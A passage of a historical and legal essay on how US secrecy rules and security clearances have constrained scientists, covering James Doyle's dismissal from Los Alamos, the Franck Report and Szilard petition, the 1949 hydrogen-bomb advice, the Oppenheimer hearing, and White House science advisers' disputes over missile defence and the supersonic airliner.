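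The majority reasoned that the president's authority over secrets comes from the Constitution and not only from Congress. It saw a clearance decision as a prediction about what someone might do, and thought outsiders were badly placed to judge how much risk an agency should accept. An agency may grant a clearance only if this is "clearly consistent" with national security, so it must resolve doubts against the applicant. But the board normally requires an agency to show that its grounds for dismissing someone are more likely true than not. The majority was also concerned that, under that test, an agency might have to keep people it had real doubts about.

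The board can still review whether the agency followed its procedures, whether the job needed a clearance and whether the employee could have moved to other work, but not whether the agency's stated reason was sound. Someone who suspects that an agency acted because of an article therefore cannot prove it in the most natural way, by showing that the official explanation makes no sense. The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and Congress has since passed some protection against agencies using clearances to retaliate.

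Losing a clearance can end a scientist's influence even if they lose nothing else, as happened to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954. An employer can have much the same effect without accusing the scientist of anything, by deciding that they no longer need access to classified information.

### James Doyle at Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked for 17 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. His employer was Los Alamos National Security, the private company that ran the laboratory for the Energy Department. He studied ways to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals.

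Doyle wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?" in his own time. In it he called nuclear deterrence a myth and argued that luck had saved the world from several catastrophes. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, reported his story in July 2014. Doyle had published an article in 2010 proposing research money for arms reduction. By his account, his division leader then told him that the laboratory would check his future pieces for "message and political content". Another manager read a draft of the later article and wanted more pro-nuclear argument in it. Doyle and his supervisor both recalled that this manager raised no concern about secrets.

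According to the laboratory's later review, its rules did not require Doyle to submit something he had written at home. He submitted it anyway, and a classification analyst approved it for unlimited release on 29 January 2013. *Survival*, the journal of a London research institute, published it online a few days later.

A scientist in the weapons programme then complained that the article might contain classified information. A staff member of the House Armed Services Committee raised the same question. Scott Gibbs, a senior manager, told the Center that as far as he knew the staff member had not objected to the article's point of view. Within a week of publication the chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, met Doyle and three trained reviewers, who told him they found nothing secret. Gerth overruled them, and officials at the Energy Department and the State Department later agreed with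 him.

Officials never publicly identified the secret. The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrets got loose at nuclear weapons laboratory, an auditor says* judged that it was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear weapons, which are widely known but which American officials avoid confirming. Gibbs said the government had long disagreed internally over whether the material should be classified. Doyle could not discuss any of this. After leaving the laboratory, he would not even name the article, though anyone could still read it online because nobody at Los Alamos had tried to have it withdrawn.

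The sanctions began with Doyle's home computer, which held drafts. Officials told him to bring it in so that they could delete them. He refused, then gave way when they threatened to dock him a day's pay for each day he held out. The laboratory suspended his clearance for nuclear weapons information for 30 days because he had resisted, cancelled his work travel and put him on unpaid leave for a day. It also withdrew his access to SCI. Gibbs called the withdrawal routine, since people keep such access only while a project requires it. Doyle's lawyer, Mark Zaid, pointed out that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked the access, but could not appeal when it stopped sponsoring him.

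An internal review in September 2013 found that Doyle had followed the rules in good faith, and that poor training and disagreement among reviewers had left staff in "an unacceptable situation". The reviewer also found no infringement of intellectual freedom, because he judged that the officials who classified the article had acted in good faith too. He did not explain how he reached that judgment.

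Doyle filed a retaliation complaint under the Energy Department's protections for contractors' employees. The department's nuclear security agency dismissed it, partly because he had disclosed classified information. *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), a decision by the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, rejected that reason but upheld the dismissal on another ground. To qualify for protection, Doyle had to have reported a "substantial violation" of a rule, and the office found only "a debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied guidance. This test is hard for scientists to pass because classification disputes are usually debatable.

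The office issued its decision on 24 June 2014. On 7 July the Center for Public Integrity asked the nuclear security agency about the case, and the laboratory dismissed Doyle the next day. According to press reports attached to the appeal by his lawyer's firm, Mark S. Zaid, P.C. (2014), the laboratory called this a layoff for lack of funding in his field, "unrelated to his publications or professional writings".

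There is evidence for both accounts. The timing and small scale of the cuts favour Doyle's. He was one of only 14 people laid off that year from a workforce of more than 10,000, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015) by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group that later employed him. But his former supervisor, who spoke well of him, said that money for his kind of work had been hard to find for years. Zaid's claim that Doyle had a 2 percent chance of being the one person chosen from a group of 50 adds little, since the same figure would apply to anyone the laboratory picked.

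Zaid appealed to the energy secretary. The White House's classification order lets an agency reclassify information it has properly declassified and released only if the head of the agency approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing attention to it. Nobody can recover an article from the open internet. The department could have answered that no one had declassified the fact and that an analyst had merely missed it, but it never had to argue the point because it declined to take up the petition. The Project On Government Oversight expressed disappointment at that decision in *Concerned Groups Highlight Problems with DOE's Treatment of Political Scientist*.

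After the case drew protests, Frank Klotz, the head of the nuclear security agency, asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate the dismissal. The inspector general's published report, *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015), instead examined the classification office. It described, without naming Doyle, an article that matches his. Two analysts in turn had judged the article unclassified, but the classification officer then decided that it was classified. Both analysts lacked guidance on a new classification bulletin, which the same officer was supposed to supply but did not issue until almost two years after the bulletin. Gerth called the report "technically inaccurate".

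The inspector general treated the release as the mistake and did not ask whether the article should have been classified. Even if Gerth was right that the article contained classified information, the release was his office's fault, and Doyle had done more than the rules required.

Doyle believed the rule had been applied to him selectively. In *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the energy secretary, Doyle (2015) wrote that the officer who had classified his article cleared a laboratory publication containing the same information two months later, in April 2013.

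Jacobson (2015), in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*, reported that the nuclear security agency had accepted a second complaint from Doyle, about his dismissal, and that he entered mediation with the laboratory in January 2015. That August the contractor asked the Energy Department to throw out the complaint. Doyle and Nuclear Watch said the promised inquiry into his dismissal had still not taken place. The Department of Energy Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Whistleblower Cases*, which lists rulings from the end of December 2015 to December 2020, includes none under Doyle's name. The parties may have settled, Doyle may have withdrawn, or the office may have ruled in the autumn of 2015.

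### Proposals for reform

Officials at Los Alamos and the Energy Department concluded that they needed more review. They urged that employees submit everything they write on subjects related to their work, including what they write at home, and the internal reviewer recommended the same. The head of the department's classification office argued that when a publication identifies an author as a laboratory employee, readers assume the author is drawing on inside knowledge. Requiring employees to submit all such writing would end the confusion about who must submit, but it would also give managers a say over every article, including those they dislike.

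In 2017 Congress's intelligence committees asked the director of national intelligence for a single review policy across the intelligence agencies, with timely and impartial decisions that authors could appeal. Two years later the agencies still had separate systems, which Edgar and the other plaintiffs were challenging in court. The plaintiffs wanted clearer rules on what to submit and less discretion for reviewers. They also wanted agencies to meet the duties that courts impose on other censors, which are to decide quickly and to go to court to justify any cut the author disputes. The last of these would matter most, because the author must now usually sue, and the subject can drop out of the news in the meantime.

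The AI classification tools that the Pentagon began planning for in October 2026 might shorten the review queue if agencies used them on manuscripts. They would not have settled Doyle's case, because someone had to decide whether a standing policy or a newer bulletin applied. Doyle argued that Gerth should have followed the policy, which was to make no comment on classified information already in public, but Gerth relied on the bulletin.

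A narrower reform would directly address what happened to Doyle. An agency could promise not to discipline an author who relied on its written approval, or withdraw the author's access. Agencies will not promise that an approval is final, because reviewers do miss things and an agency must be able to stop further publication when they do. The narrower promise would leave that power intact and give authors the protection that officials already cite as a reason to submit.

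## Nuclear advisers from 1945 to 1954

No official had asked James Doyle for his article, but between 1945 and 1954 American officials repeatedly asked scientists what to do about nuclear weapons and then kept the answers secret. Most of those papers are now public, so historians can trace which objections reached decision-makers, who summarised them on the way, and how long citizens waited to read them.

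### The Franck Report

In the spring of 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. Four physicists formed its scientific panel: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Thousands of other people worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Any of them who objected to using the bomb could raise their objections only with the panel or the Army.

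Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did object. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, called themselves a small group of citizens who knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts and the project's own staff would scatter to universities after the war. The country also could not corner the world's uranium. A larger stock of bombs would not make it safe either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. In their view, only an international agreement could protect the country, and other nations were unlikely to trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning.

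The group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan later if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. Even if international agreement was hopeless, they argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb while it built up its lead. The arms race would begin as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

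The scientific panel gave its own view on 16 June 1945 in a two-page Top Secret note, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that its colleagues disagreed with one another, and it described both sides fairly. It advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

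Franck's group gave priority to controlling the weapon after the war, while the panel gave more weight to saving American lives in the war with Japan and thought that military use might also improve international relations. The panel disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, which made up most of what Stimson had to decide. A different answer from the panel might not have mattered, since the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

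Franck tried to deliver his report to Stimson, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of Washington, so he left it with an assistant, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton, whose panel was supposed to represent the scientists, added a cover note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever saw it. Army officials later inked over parts of every copy. The Franck Report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censor changed "million" to "thousand". The censor also softened a line urging that military tacticians should not make the decision alone, which spared the Army embarrassment but protected no secret.

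### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His petition of 17 July 1945 asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility before deciding. Some colleagues had refused to sign an earlier draft that asked for a simpler ban, and others opposed the petition altogether. A counter-petition from Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, asked whether the country should go on shedding American blood when it had the means to a speedy victory.

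The microbiologist Howard Gest signed the Szilard petition at Oak Ridge as a young chemist. He later searched the National Archives and, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 150 signatures on three versions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, looked for a way to act against Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser on 4 July 1945 to ask about a 1943 meeting with Szilard. If Szilard had mentioned secrets there, Groves could have had him charged.

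Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. An officer explained in a May 1946 memorandum that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to give their views through the panel. The panel's four members, who disagreed with the petitioners, had given those views only one paragraph.

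Nichols had recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". His comments show how much an intermediary can shape what a reader learns. In a poll of the Chicago scientists, 15 percent had favoured whatever military use would end the war fastest, and 46 percent had favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols counted both groups as supporters of the existing plans. *U.S. News and World Report* later added the 46 percent to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and reported that 72 percent had favoured a demonstration first. The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" was vague enough to allow either reading, but only Nichols's went up the chain of command in 1945.

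The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, opposed using the bomb without warning and obtained an interview with Truman. According to Alice Kimball Smith, whom Gest quotes, Truman told Bard that he had considered the question of an invasion carefully. Gest thought the momentum toward using the bomb was too great by then. Secrecy affected what the public learned afterwards more than it affected the petition's outcome.

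Before Hiroshima, there was a real reason to keep Szilard's petition secret, because it revealed that the bomb existed. That reason no longer applied after 6 August. Szilard announced that he would treat the text as unclassified and offered it to the journal *Science*. The Army then told him to treat it as secret again and warned that publication would breach his employment contract with the University of Chicago. Szilard complained to the university's chancellor that the Army's definition of "Secret" covered information that might injure the prestige of any government activity. He recalled that the officer who wrote to him supposed Groves was worried about readers learning of dissension in the project. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the project, printed a version of the Franck Report in May 1946. The government did not declassify the petition until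 September 1958.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

After the Soviet test, some officials and physicists pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". Congress had put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of nuclear weapons work. Oppenheimer chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, while the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

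None of the eight advisers endorsed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) described a weapon in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a scarcer form that ignites more easily. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding one. The members still gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in three. Because deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding more, only the means of delivery would limit the size of the explosion. The members wrote that the weapon would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

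The same report called for a study of new plants to make fissionable material and for more work on tactical atomic bombs, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They disagreed over what the United States should promise about the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They replied to the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that American work would not deter them, and that a large stock of atomic bombs could answer any attack. They thought the country could set an example and limit "the totality of war" by holding back.

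Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They proposed that the president tell the world it was wrong to begin such a programme and invite other nations to promise not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge could work without inspectors. The disagreement was about whether American restraint made sense if the Soviet Union refused to join.

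Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, answered both opinions in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He had talked to military experts and thought the weapon might be critically useful against a large enemy force. He noted that scientists had also called the atomic bomb a weapon of unprecedented destruction before the government built it. He also noted, correctly, that in 1945 the scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had recommended research on the reactions that a hydrogen bomb would use. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that most of the scientists involved changed their minds at least once, and that Fermi had been urging work on the Super until that month.

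Unlike Szilard's petition, this advice reached the president. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* includes the memorandum in which the commissioners told Truman about it. Truman went against the advice, announcing on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Almost nobody outside the government could compare his decision with the advice, because the report was secret. The government declassified nearly all of it in 1974.

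The committee had instead asked officials to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, which would name deuterium as the main source of energy and describe the scale of the destruction, but leave out tritium and how to ignite the weapon. So the people with the fullest access to the secrets thought that citizens could debate the bomb without learning how to build one. Truman received frank private advice, which was compatible with public debate here, but the public did not get that debate.

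### Censorship and candour, 1950 to 1953

Truman's announcement started a public argument among scientists. Twelve well-known physicists called for a pledge on the use of hydrogen bombs. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950) reported that in March the Federation of American Scientists and the leaders of ten other organisations asked Truman to appoint a commission that would set out the choices "in order that the public may exercise an informed judgment". The same newsletter described the federation's own call for a commission as "a rejected hope".

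To restrict technical debate about the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered everyone in its programme to keep silent about the weapon and asked people who had left to do the same. The order covered even non-secret information already in print, according to *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb*, a newspaper report from Washington. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) noted that the Commission soon withdrew the wording but apparently kept the order. The order stopped the best-informed people from confirming published guesses, but also from correcting newspaper mistakes.

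Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote an article for the April 1950 issue of *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission saw a draft he had circulated among colleagues and telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, but some copies had already been printed. According to a history in *Scientific American*, when asked for their objections, officials replied that any details could compromise national security. They finally agreed to publication with some deletions. On 20 March, a Commission agent supervised the burning of 3,000 copies and the melting of the type. Gerard Piel, the magazine's publisher, said that the cuts included information already in print.

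The censors left Bethe's main argument alone. In the version of *The Hydrogen Bomb* that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the same month, Bethe (1950) used public facts to calculate the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as Hiroshima's. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so one mile becomes ten, and a single bomb could destroy most of greater New York. Lethal burns would reach 20 miles or more. He then argued that Americans objected mainly to Soviet methods, not Soviet aims, and would invalidate their cause by resorting to mass slaughter. Readers could not learn that eight government advisers had opposed a crash programme on similar grounds in October.

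After the burning, Piel feared that someone in the Commission would leak the affair to anti-Communist investigators in Congress, so he told *The New York Times* first, and its front-page story protected him. An employee with a security clearance could not have gone to a newspaper so easily.

In 1952 the State Department asked Oppenheimer to chair a panel on disarmament. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. In a secret report completed in January 1953, the panel urged the government to be candid with Americans about the arms race and about how little a larger arsenal would add to their safety. Oppenheimer made a similar case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that July, comparing the United States and the Soviet Union to scorpions in a bottle, but he could not give figures for their arsenals.

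### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, formerly the chief aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. In December the Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended his clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition as a colonel, signed the letter of charges.

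Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communist friends, relatives and causes, many of which the Army had known about when it cleared him in 1943. The last charge concerned his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral grounds and had claimed that it was not feasible, that the country lacked the staff and facilities to build it, and that it was politically undesirable. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the bomb after Truman's decision, had discouraged other scientists from working on it, and had arranged for the committee's secret opinions to be distributed at Los Alamos to turn its leading staff against the project. The letter quoted the committee's estimate that the project had a better than even chance of success, which undercuts the claim that Oppenheimer had called the bomb unfeasible.

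A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army, chaired it, with the businessman Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. The hearing was formally an inquiry, so the rules that protect defendants at trial did not apply. The members first spent a week reading FBI files that the defence could not see. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had a security clearance. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, at first chose not to apply for one. When he changed his mind, the Commission did not grant it in time, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passing on his conversations with his lawyers.

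Robb questioned Oppenheimer closely about the 1949 report. Oppenheimer was testifying from memory about documents he no longer had permission to read. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first said that the committee had not meant its opposition to the bomb to be permanent, then admitted that he had signed a statement that it "should never be produced". He had also testified that the committee was surprisingly unanimous. Robb then produced a letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer before the meeting, reluctantly favouring work on the bomb. The Commission had taken the letter from Oppenheimer's own files.

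Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary. He told the board that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire on 30 June anyway.

On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets. They objected to his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence and his lack of candour in parts of his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing", because they believed the work would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. They did not accept that he had distributed the secret opinions to turn the staff against the project, or that he had urged others not to work on it. Evans dissented, arguing that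 the Commission had known nearly all the damaging facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

The five commissioners voted four to one on 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's contract ran out, to deny him access to Restricted Data. In the majority opinion, Strauss dropped Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb as a reason and wrote that he had been "entitled to his opinion". Strauss relied on defects of character and on Oppenheimer's associations, above all a wartime approach by a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who told Oppenheimer of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he delayed reporting the approach and then lied to security officers about the details. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented, pointing out that years of surveillance had produced no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

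Oppenheimer did lie, and a security board could fairly hold that against him. But the commission's majority also wrote that the board had attached no importance to his views on the hydrogen bomb, which is hard to reconcile with what Gray and Morgan wrote. Strauss, who had opposed those views in 1949, started the case and helped decide it.

In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision to revoke the clearance of Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She cited a flawed process that had broken the Commission's own regulations. Courts rarely examine clearance decisions, so a later official at the Commission's successor agency was the most likely person to reverse this one.

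### Did the hearing silence other advisers?

Many scientists thought the Oppenheimer case would discourage advisers from dissenting. Vannevar Bush told the security board that nobody should judge a man's fitness to serve his country because he had expressed strong opinions, and hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. The board's finding that Oppenheimer had not supported the hydrogen bomb programme enthusiastically was especially worrying for advisers. They could avoid Communist friends and tell security officers the truth without compromising their advice, but they could not advise honestly on a programme they were required to support enthusiastically.

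Advisers also learned that their confidential statements might be published. Gray had assured witnesses that the Commission would treat the hearing as private and would not release it on its own initiative, but in June 1954 the Commission published the nearly thousand-page transcript. Oppenheimer, whose clearance was at issue, had read aloud from the 1949 opinions he had helped to write, so the public first saw some of that advice in the transcript.

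Some advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb kept their positions. Rabi signed the fiercest attack on the bomb, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and kept the post until 1956, even after defending Oppenheimer at the hearing. Bethe criticised the bomb in public and remained a government adviser for decades. Edward Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands than Oppenheimer's, and many physicists shunned him for it. Among scientists, at least for a time, helping the prosecution damaged a physicist's reputation more than opposing the weapon did.

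Some of the pressure predated the hearing. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* describes FBI files showing how agents intimidated atomic scientists during the McCarthy years. Galison and Bernstein mention accounts, which they do not vouch for, that Conant lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because he had opposed the Super. In 1949, before anyone had lost a clearance for advice like theirs, the eight advisers kept their objections private because they had agreed to advise in confidence.

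Oppenheimer's hearing plausibly made opposition riskier for advisers who had something in their past that an opponent could use, but the claim that it silenced a generation of scientists goes too far. Oppenheimer's views were no more extreme than Rabi's, but his security file was much thicker. Few advisers could have judged their own risk, because they could not read their files.

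## White House science advisers and missile defence, 1957 to 2000

Three years after the Oppenheimer hearing, scientists gained a regular place in the White House. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower turned an existing panel of advisers into the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its eighteen scientists and engineers served four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to a 1974 book. The president's full-time science adviser chaired the committee. Hans Bethe, who had argued publicly against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, joined PSAC's panel on strategic weapons.

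### Access in exchange for silence

PSAC's members accepted terms common among government advisers. They could read secret files, question generals and tell the president he was wrong. In return, they kept their advice private. Officials also expected them to stay quiet about presidential decisions they disliked. Keeping advice private protects the president's deliberations. Silence about decisions is a much broader restriction, because an adviser can criticise a decision using public facts without revealing what anyone told the president.

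No statute required that wider silence, but advisers who broke it risked losing their access. In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) examined how this trade of silence for access worked in a series of disputes over technology. They wrote in the chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma* that officials expected advisers to abide by final decisions or "get off the team".

For ten years the bargain gave scientists real influence over missile defence, the attempt to destroy nuclear missiles before they reach their targets. In November 1957 the Army proposed building a system within three years for 6.7 billion dollars. President Eisenhower consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and rejected the proposal. John Kennedy attacked that decision in the 1960 election campaign, but after he won, his science advisers persuaded him not to build a system either.

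Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, sat with Bethe on the strategic weapons panel. Garwin (2012), in *Physicists and Effective Public Policy*, recalled that the panel sent the president a Top Secret memo every year on the Army's latest proposal. In each memo, the panel estimated what the system could do, then explained how an enemy could defeat it. The enemy could use technical countermeasures or different tactics, send more warheads than the system could handle, or use a small fraction of its warheads to destroy the system.

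By 1967 the science advisers' advice no longer settled whether to deploy missile defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress were pressing for deployment. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, invited every former presidential science adviser and every past or present director of defence research to meet President Johnson. All except John Foster, the current director, argued against deployment. Richard Nixon, then preparing to run for president, threatened to make an issue of any delay. Four days later, McNamara announced a "light" system called Sentinel to defend against Chinese missiles.

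In the same speech McNamara argued against a heavy system to stop Soviet missiles and named seven scientists who had all opposed one. As *Advice and Dissent* points out, he did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light system he was announcing. The scientists had given their views in confidence, so the public could not tell that McNamara had left this out.

### The scientists go public

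Bethe and Garwin described countermeasures such as decoys and clouds of metal strips that confuse radar in *Scientific American* in March 1968, and concluded that a missile defence of the American population would be futile. In 1950 the government had burned copies of Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. This time the Pentagon cleared the text, but only after the two men insisted. Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone urging officials to clear the talk that he and Garwin based the article on, and Foster cleared it on a Saturday. Garwin said he had submitted his own talk for comment, not clearance.

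The article made the same kind of argument as the secret memos. Readers did not need to know a radar's range to understand that a cheap decoy could waste an expensive interceptor. Many Americans had a simpler objection, which was that Sentinel's interceptors carried nuclear warheads and the government planned to put some of them near suburbs. *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of the same book, credits suburban residents with defeating the system, with help from scientists who informed and organised them. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard.

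A Senate subcommittee chaired by Albert Gore then held hearings, where former advisers testified against the Safeguard system. According to Primack and von Hippel, almost all serving PSAC members also opposed it, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who gave Safeguard limited support.

Garwin remembered the White House's position differently. Some members asked Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, whether they should resign before testifying, and DuBridge told them the president wanted them to stay because Congress ought to hear their personal views. Both accounts could be accurate, since Garwin also thought other White House staff disliked the testimony. One paper in a declassified White House collection, *PSAC MM Defense JAN 1970* (1970), warned that doubts about Safeguard's ability to protect missile bases would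 certainly leak and would strengthen opponents' arguments even against the part of the system Nixon had already approved.

Officials also misdescribed the advice they had received. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told the senators that he had discussed the review with Wolfgang Panofsky, a former chairman of PSAC's strategic weapons panel. Two days later Panofsky testified that the two men had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He also called the decision to deploy unwise.

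The next year Foster told the subcommittee that a panel of scientists he had assembled, most of whom he recalled as opponents of Safeguard, had nonetheless reported that the equipment "will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the panel had made no such finding. Goldberger then testified that the deployment was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any angle. According to the report, which the Pentagon released a month later, a more cost-effective defence of the missile bases could be devised, and the members had not agreed on Safeguard's value against a Chinese attack.

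In all the disputes that Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when officials had misrepresented them by name. An official who cited "the experts" without naming anyone therefore ran little risk of being contradicted by them.

The opponents did not stop Safeguard outright, but in 1969 the Senate authorised the first two sites only because the vice-president cast a deciding vote. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, thought that no earlier public debate about a weapon had been so intense or bitter. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two sites of up to 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they agreed to cut this to one site. The scientists gave senators technical reasons to oppose the system, but senators also had constituents who did not want nuclear warheads nearby.

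### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

The airliner dispute tested the bargain more directly, because it involved one adviser, one confidential report and very few military secrets. In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner, partly to compete with Concorde, the British-French project. He told Congress that officials might have to redirect or end the programme if the technical problems were too hard, the economics were poor or the sonic boom disturbed the public too much.

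By 1969 all three had happened, according to Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport*. Kennedy's plan called for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, but Boeing's design had grown to 750,000. The heavier aircraft would also make a stronger sonic boom, reaching 3.5 pounds per square foot while accelerating. The plan had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to close-range thunder or an explosion.

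Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport programme. A committee of senior officials carried out one, and its panels' reports were highly unfavourable. DuBridge convened a group of outside experts under Garwin for the other, which recommended ending the contracts and withdrawing the government's support. In September 1969 Nixon announced that the programme would continue. Representative Henry Reuss, who opposed the aircraft, got the officials' papers released that autumn, but the White House kept the Garwin Report secret. Congress still approved the money by much the same margin as before.

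DuBridge kept to the bargain, though it did some damage to his reputation. In March 1969 he had written that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial attraction nor public acceptance. A year later he told Reuss that it would be unfortunate if people thought the Garwin Report was "highly critical" of the programme. He told another congressman that he was "a soldier" and would support the president's decision.

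After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin Report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He did not disclose the report, but he showed the committees that each time Boeing failed to meet the terms of its contract, the Federal Aviation Administration had written easier terms. He also calculated that the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The limit for a jumbo jet was 108 decibels on a scale of perceived noise, and the supersonic aircraft would produce 125. A sound's power increases tenfold with every 10 decibels, so a difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times the power. The comparison was correct but easy to misread, because a listener would judge the noise only about three times as great.

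Garwin went on to write to newspapers, appear on television and visit the programme's supporters in Congress. *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) quotes a 1970 *Saturday Review* interview in which he described his rule. Since he was not a full-time official, he compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve one after another as long as he does not use what he learned from one client in dealing with the next. He added that few people knew these programmes, so Congress should have the benefit of his experience too.

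In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the supersonic transport, and Congress ended the programme in the spring of 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Garwin's opposition was one of several causes. Environmental groups had made the aircraft an election issue, and fifteen leading economists had opposed it. William Shurcliff, a physicist, ran a citizens' league against the sonic boom from his home in his spare time, using only public information. Primack and von Hippel thought he was perhaps the most effective scientist in the campaign. Garwin's advisory work brought attention to his views, but opponents could win the argument without his report.

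### *Soucie v. David*

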